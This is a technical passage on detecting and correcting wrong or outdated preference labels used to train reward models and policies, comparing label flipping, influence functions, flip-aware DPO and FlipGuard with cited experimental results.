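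Flipping the label would therefore be a mistake, but keeping it at full strength would overstate the evidence. Softening it means training towards a 0.57 probability for A instead of certainty. CREAM similarly softens its labels according to how often two scorers agree. Dropping the pair loses little, since training on the softened label would only push A towards a lead of 0.3 points. A second person's answer would help much more. The chance that the old label is wrong rises to 0.69 if that person chooses B and falls to 0.20 if they choose A.

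### When the scorer learned from the same labels

Independence usually fails in practice because the scorer learned from the labels it is now contradicting. Flipping still helps only if s is below e, but agreement with the labels no longer reveals s. Let b be the share of pairs on which both are wrong. The disagreement rate is then e + s − 2b, and very different scorers can produce the same rate:

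| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are wrong | 25% | 25% |
| Pairs on which label and scorer are both wrong | 0% | 15% |
| Pairs on which they disagree | 25% | 25% |
| Scorer's true error rate | 0% | 30% |
| Contradicted labels that are wrong | 100% | 40% |

Flipping on scorer A's advice would correct every label. Scorer B's advice would raise the error rate from 25% to 30%.

A reward model can share the errors in its training labels in two ways. It can memorise individual wrong labels and then never contradict them. A developer can prevent this by splitting the store into parts and checking each part with a reward model trained on the others. The reward model can also learn a mistake that many people make, such as choosing the longer answer regardless of quality, and splitting the store does not help with that. The reward model then contradicts the labels from the careful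 minority who chose a better short answer, and flipping those labels reverses the most useful ones in the store.

### Votes and wholesale flips

An early attempt at correcting labels used the average score of several reward models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, showing each model the data in a different random order. For about 25% of the training pairs, the ten models' average score was higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, even though the models had trained on those labels.

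To check what the average meant, they sorted held-out validation pairs by it and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. It agreed on 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero. In one pair with an average of 0.003, both replies to a request for a running routine ask what kind the user wants, and they are almost interchangeable. The label on such a pair is neither right nor wrong, so flipping it doesn't help.

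Reward models trained only on the fifth of training pairs that the vote scored lowest did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping those labels undid much of the harm. The vote therefore found labels that conflict with the rest of the data, but it is less certain that those labels are mistakes. On the original human validation labels, reward models trained without flipping or softening scored higher than the corrected models, though their accuracy peaked at about 4,500 training steps and then declined. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to noise, since the corrected models were steadier on labels from GPT-4. But random mistakes in the training labels could not improve predictions of separate validation labels. The uncorrected models must have learned something shared by the people who labeled both sets, which could be a bias or a preference that GPT-4 lacks.

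As with blended reward models, averaging cannot remove errors that the ten models share. Shared errors can also raise agreement among models. In the *TaP* annotations, language models agree with each other on over 90% of pairs, more often than people do.

The most direct comparison of flipped and unflipped labels comes from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*. They trained one reward model on all the human labels in a dataset, then flipped every label that it contradicted. This changed 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with DPO on each version and measured how often its responses beat those of the supervised model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge:

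| | Original labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| TL;DR | 59.4% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts, the gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be sampling error, while the gain on TL;DR could easily be. The researchers conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. Flipping may instead have made the labels more consistent, and so easier for a small policy to learn, without making them more accurate. Also, the judge was a language model told to favour concise answers, so the result does not show that the original labellers would have preferred the new policy.

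The rest of the paper used the labels as ground truth after the flips, so every label its experiments treated as a person's answer was one that a reward model had either agreed with or overwritten. Anyone who flips labels in a live store should keep the original label in a separate field. Otherwise, the next reward model will be trained on its predecessor's flips as if they were human labels, and nobody will be able to undo them.

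### Asking people about the suspicious labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues use contradictions mainly to choose which pairs people should judge. A language model labels all the pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels ranks the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label. The system automatically flips the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people judge the next most doubtful pairs. For the following round, the system leaves out many of the remaining doubtful labels and repeats each human answer four times, so that the other labels don't outweigh the few corrections.

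A reward model first trained on GPT-4o mini's labels for a quarter of HH-RLHF improved from 75.0% to 87.7% accuracy in five rounds, with simulated human answers for 4% of the pairs in each round. Without human answers, when the model could learn only from its own disagreements with the labels, accuracy reached just 75.7%. One would expect so small a gain if the model shares its mistakes with the labels. Accuracy was also only 75.8% when the system used human answers but neither repeated them nor left out doubtful labels. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulated answers were the flipped labels and so followed patterns that a reward model could learn.

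Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use a small set of trusted labels to search for harmful ones. An influence function estimates how the loss on the trusted set would change if one training label d counted slightly more:

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell(d)$$

The gradient ∇ℓ(d) is the direction in which the label pushes the reward model's parameters. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse converts that push into an estimated shift in the parameters. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the trusted loss gives the estimated effect on that loss. A positive result means the label makes the reward model worse at predicting the trusted labels.

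Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. A randomly chosen flipped label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time. When they flipped 4.17% of labels to favour flattery, the figure was 71.1%. Other scoring methods, including the reward model's own confidence in each label, reached at most about 62%. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from a different dataset, the 80% figure fell to 62%.

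On the original data, people reviewed the 100 labels with the worst scores and 100 random ones:

| | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst influence scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Influence scores are evidently good at finding labels worth checking, but they are a poor basis for flipping labels automatically. Flipping all 100 suspect labels would correct 47 and make 38 correct ones wrong.

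The choice of trusted set also determines what counts as a mistake. To find the bias towards length, Min and colleagues used trusted pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer. Flipping the worst 9.84% of the training labels raised accuracy on such pairs from 49.9% to 64.1%, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer. Overall accuracy, weighted by the sizes of the two sets, went from about 47% to 49%, still no better than guessing, so the flips mostly replaced one bias with another. In an old store, a trusted set of current labels would flag both mistakes and outdated preferences, because both make current labels harder to predict.

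### Modelling the chance of a flip

The developer can also leave the labels as they are and estimate how likely each is to be wrong. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), Xu, Ye and colleagues treat labelling as two steps. A person forms a preference, with probability p for the response that the label names as the winner. Something then reverses the label with probability ε, which differs from pair to pair. The probability of the recorded label, and the loss, are

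$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad L = -\log \tilde p$$

Ordinary DPO pushes the policy towards the recorded winner with a strength of 1 − p. The new loss multiplies this by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the recorded winner is A and the policy's implicit reward gives A a 0.31 chance. With ε = 0, the push towards A is 0.69. It drops to 0.26 with ε = 0.25 and to zero with ε = 0.5. With ε = 0.8, it becomes −0.21, so training moves the policy towards B even though the stored label is still A. The label can regain its influence if the estimate of ε later changes.

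The method estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are to the policy, and the policy's implicit rewards. It alternates between updating this estimate and updating the policy. In the main experiments, the researchers reversed up to 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback and in a cleaned version of Anthropic's data. They report accuracy at predicting clean test labels for a 1-billion-parameter model:

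| | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| UltraFeedback, flipping-aware DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| Cleaned Anthropic data, DPO | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| Cleaned Anthropic data, flipping-aware DPO | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

The added flips barely hurt the method's performance, but they suit it well because a logistic model of features such as length decided which labels to reverse, and the method uses the same kind of model to find them. To make the test harder, the researchers gave the method only the lengths. Without added flips, the policy's win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO, so correcting the errors already in the data did not produce visibly better responses.

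The labels alone also cannot determine both p and ε, because replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves the probability of the recorded label unchanged. For example, 68% of labels will favour A if 80% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, but also if 20% prefer A and 80% are flipped. The method resolves this ambiguity by training the policy first, on the assumption that it will learn the dominant pattern before the exceptions. After a change in preferences, the dominant pattern may be the old one. If 900 older labels favour detailed answers and 100 recent ones favour brief answers, the method could easily treat the recent labels as the flips.

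### Separating mistakes from changed preferences

None of these methods uses a label's date, and a contradiction alone does not show whether a label was always wrong or has become outdated. To find out, a developer could show current annotators a sample of old pairs, hide the earlier choices, and have two people judge each pair. Comparing the new answers with the old label, and with each other, separates the main explanations:

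| Cause of the contradiction | New answers on the old pairs | Pattern by age of label |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer error | Mostly support the old label | None expected |
| Random labelling mistakes | Differ from old labels about as often as from each other | None |
| Less careful labellers in the past | Differ from old labels more often than from each other, in no consistent direction | A step when the group changed |
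| Preference drift | Differ from old labels more often than from each other, mostly in one direction | Disagreement grows with age |

Using two new answers per pair matters because later policies write responses that are harder to tell apart. Comparing the agreement rate on old pairs with the rate on new ones could therefore hide drift or falsely suggest it. A change in labelling instructions would look like sudden drift, but the developer should know when the instructions changed.

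Judgements repeated a few days apart show how often people disagree with themselves when their preferences have had little time to change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and were especially inconsistent when they had first called a response only "slightly better". *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate how similar two responses were, and reversed the order of the responses on the second showing. The same precaution is useful for preference judgements because it prevents a habit of choosing the first response from being mistaken for consistency.

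This much noise makes drift hard to detect. If a share d of true preferences has reversed and people would otherwise repeat their answer with probability A, the agreement rate falls by d(2A − 1). With A = 0.68, a reversal in 10% of pairs lowers agreement by only 3.6 percentage points. Detecting that drop reliably would require about 2,700 old pairs from each period and as many repeat judgements for comparison. If A were 0.90, about 290 of each would be enough. A developer could raise A by testing only pairs on which the original labeller had a strong preference, though strong preferences may be the slowest to change.

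A cheaper check is to train a reward model on only the newest labels and count how many labels from each earlier month it contradicts. If contradictions increase steadily with the labels' age, that could be a sign of drift, but it could also mean that the reward model judges older policies' responses badly. Only new human answers can distinguish these explanations. If there is drift, its speed is the missing number in the earlier calculation of how many rounds of labels to keep.

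No published study seems to have carried out the full test on stored preference labels, so a developer who attributes a contradicted label to drift is currently guessing. Keswani and colleagues repeated the same kidney-allocation choices for up to two weeks, which is too short to show much about labels collected over years. The Chatbot Arena analysis covers more than a year, but it compares votes on the same pairs of models, whose responses differed between votes.

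### Negative flips and consistency

The same uncertainty affects tests of whether an updated model has got worse. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the negative flip rate as the share of prompts on which a policy's response after preference training loses to that of the supervised model it started from. A policy can win more often than it loses and still have a high negative flip rate.

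Their method adds a term to the training loss when it detects such a flip:

$$L = L_{\text{align}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[\text{flip}]\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here L_align is the ordinary PPO or DPO loss, and γ sets the strength of the added term. With PPO, a flip occurs when the reward model scores the earlier policy's response higher than the new policy's, and y is the earlier response. With DPO, a flip occurs when the labelled winner is less likely under the new policy than under the earlier one, and y is that winner. In both cases, the added term trains the policy to imitate y.

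Zhu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF, Reddit summaries and CVALUES, a Chinese dataset on safety and responsibility. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the results were:

| | Negative flip rate, without → with FlipGuard | Win rate, without → with FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, PPO | 26.5 → 24.1% | 32.2 → 36.4% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 39.9 → 31.9% | 35.4 → 45.9% |
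| HH-RLHF, PPO | 24.1 → 20.5% | 56.0 → 55.8% |
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 32.2 → 28.3% | 50.0 → 44.1% |
| Summaries, PPO | 38.2 → 23.0% | 18.6 → 26.0% |
| Summaries, DPO | 48.2 → 23.1% | 27.2 → 56.8% |
| CVALUES, PPO | 20.1 → 16.1% | 59.7 → 64.9% |
| CVALUES, DPO | 53.6 → 28.0% | 28.7 → 51.4% |

Negative flips fell in all eight settings. On HH-RLHF with DPO, the win rate fell too, so the policy lost less often partly by improving less often. Some of the benefit comes from imitation in general. Applying the added term to every response, flipped or not, led to fewer negative flips than FlipGuard, as judged by a reward model, in both the UltraFeedback and the summary experiments with DPO.

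The negative flip rate depends heavily on the judge. For the UltraFeedback policy trained with ordinary DPO, it was 55.9% according to a reward model, 39.9% according to GPT-4 Turbo and 24.1% according to Llama 3 70B. The rate also needs a baseline, because it would be about 50% for two equally good policies if the judge never called a tie.

A developer can apply the same idea to reward models by counting the trusted pairs that the old version ranked correctly and the new one ranks wrongly. If accuracy rises from 70% to 72% and the versions disagree on 18% of pairs, the new version has corrected 10% of the pairs and introduced errors in 8%. Much of this disagreement may be chance, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that retraining with the same configuration changed the order of 15 to 19% of pairs. If accuracy stayed the same, half of those changes would be new errors, giving a negative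 flip rate of 7.5 to 9.5%.

Consistency protects quality where the standard has stayed the same, as in mathematics, where changing preferences don't alter which answers are correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary DPO reduced accuracy from 39.9% to 5.5%. With FlipGuard added, accuracy fell only to 24.7%.

Where preferences have changed, the negative flip rate penalises the improvement the developer wants. If people have come to prefer brief answers on 30% of the test prompts, a policy that follows them perfectly has a negative flip rate of at least 30% under a judge that applies the old preferences. FlipGuard's training term carries this risk mainly with DPO, where it protects whichever response the stored label marks as the winner. An outdated label then has more influence on training just as the policy starts to move away from it. With PPO, the term compares responses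 using the reward model, so an up-to-date reward model would let the policy move away from the old preferences. A developer could avoid the risk by applying the term only to pairs that have checkable answers or labels confirmed by current annotators.
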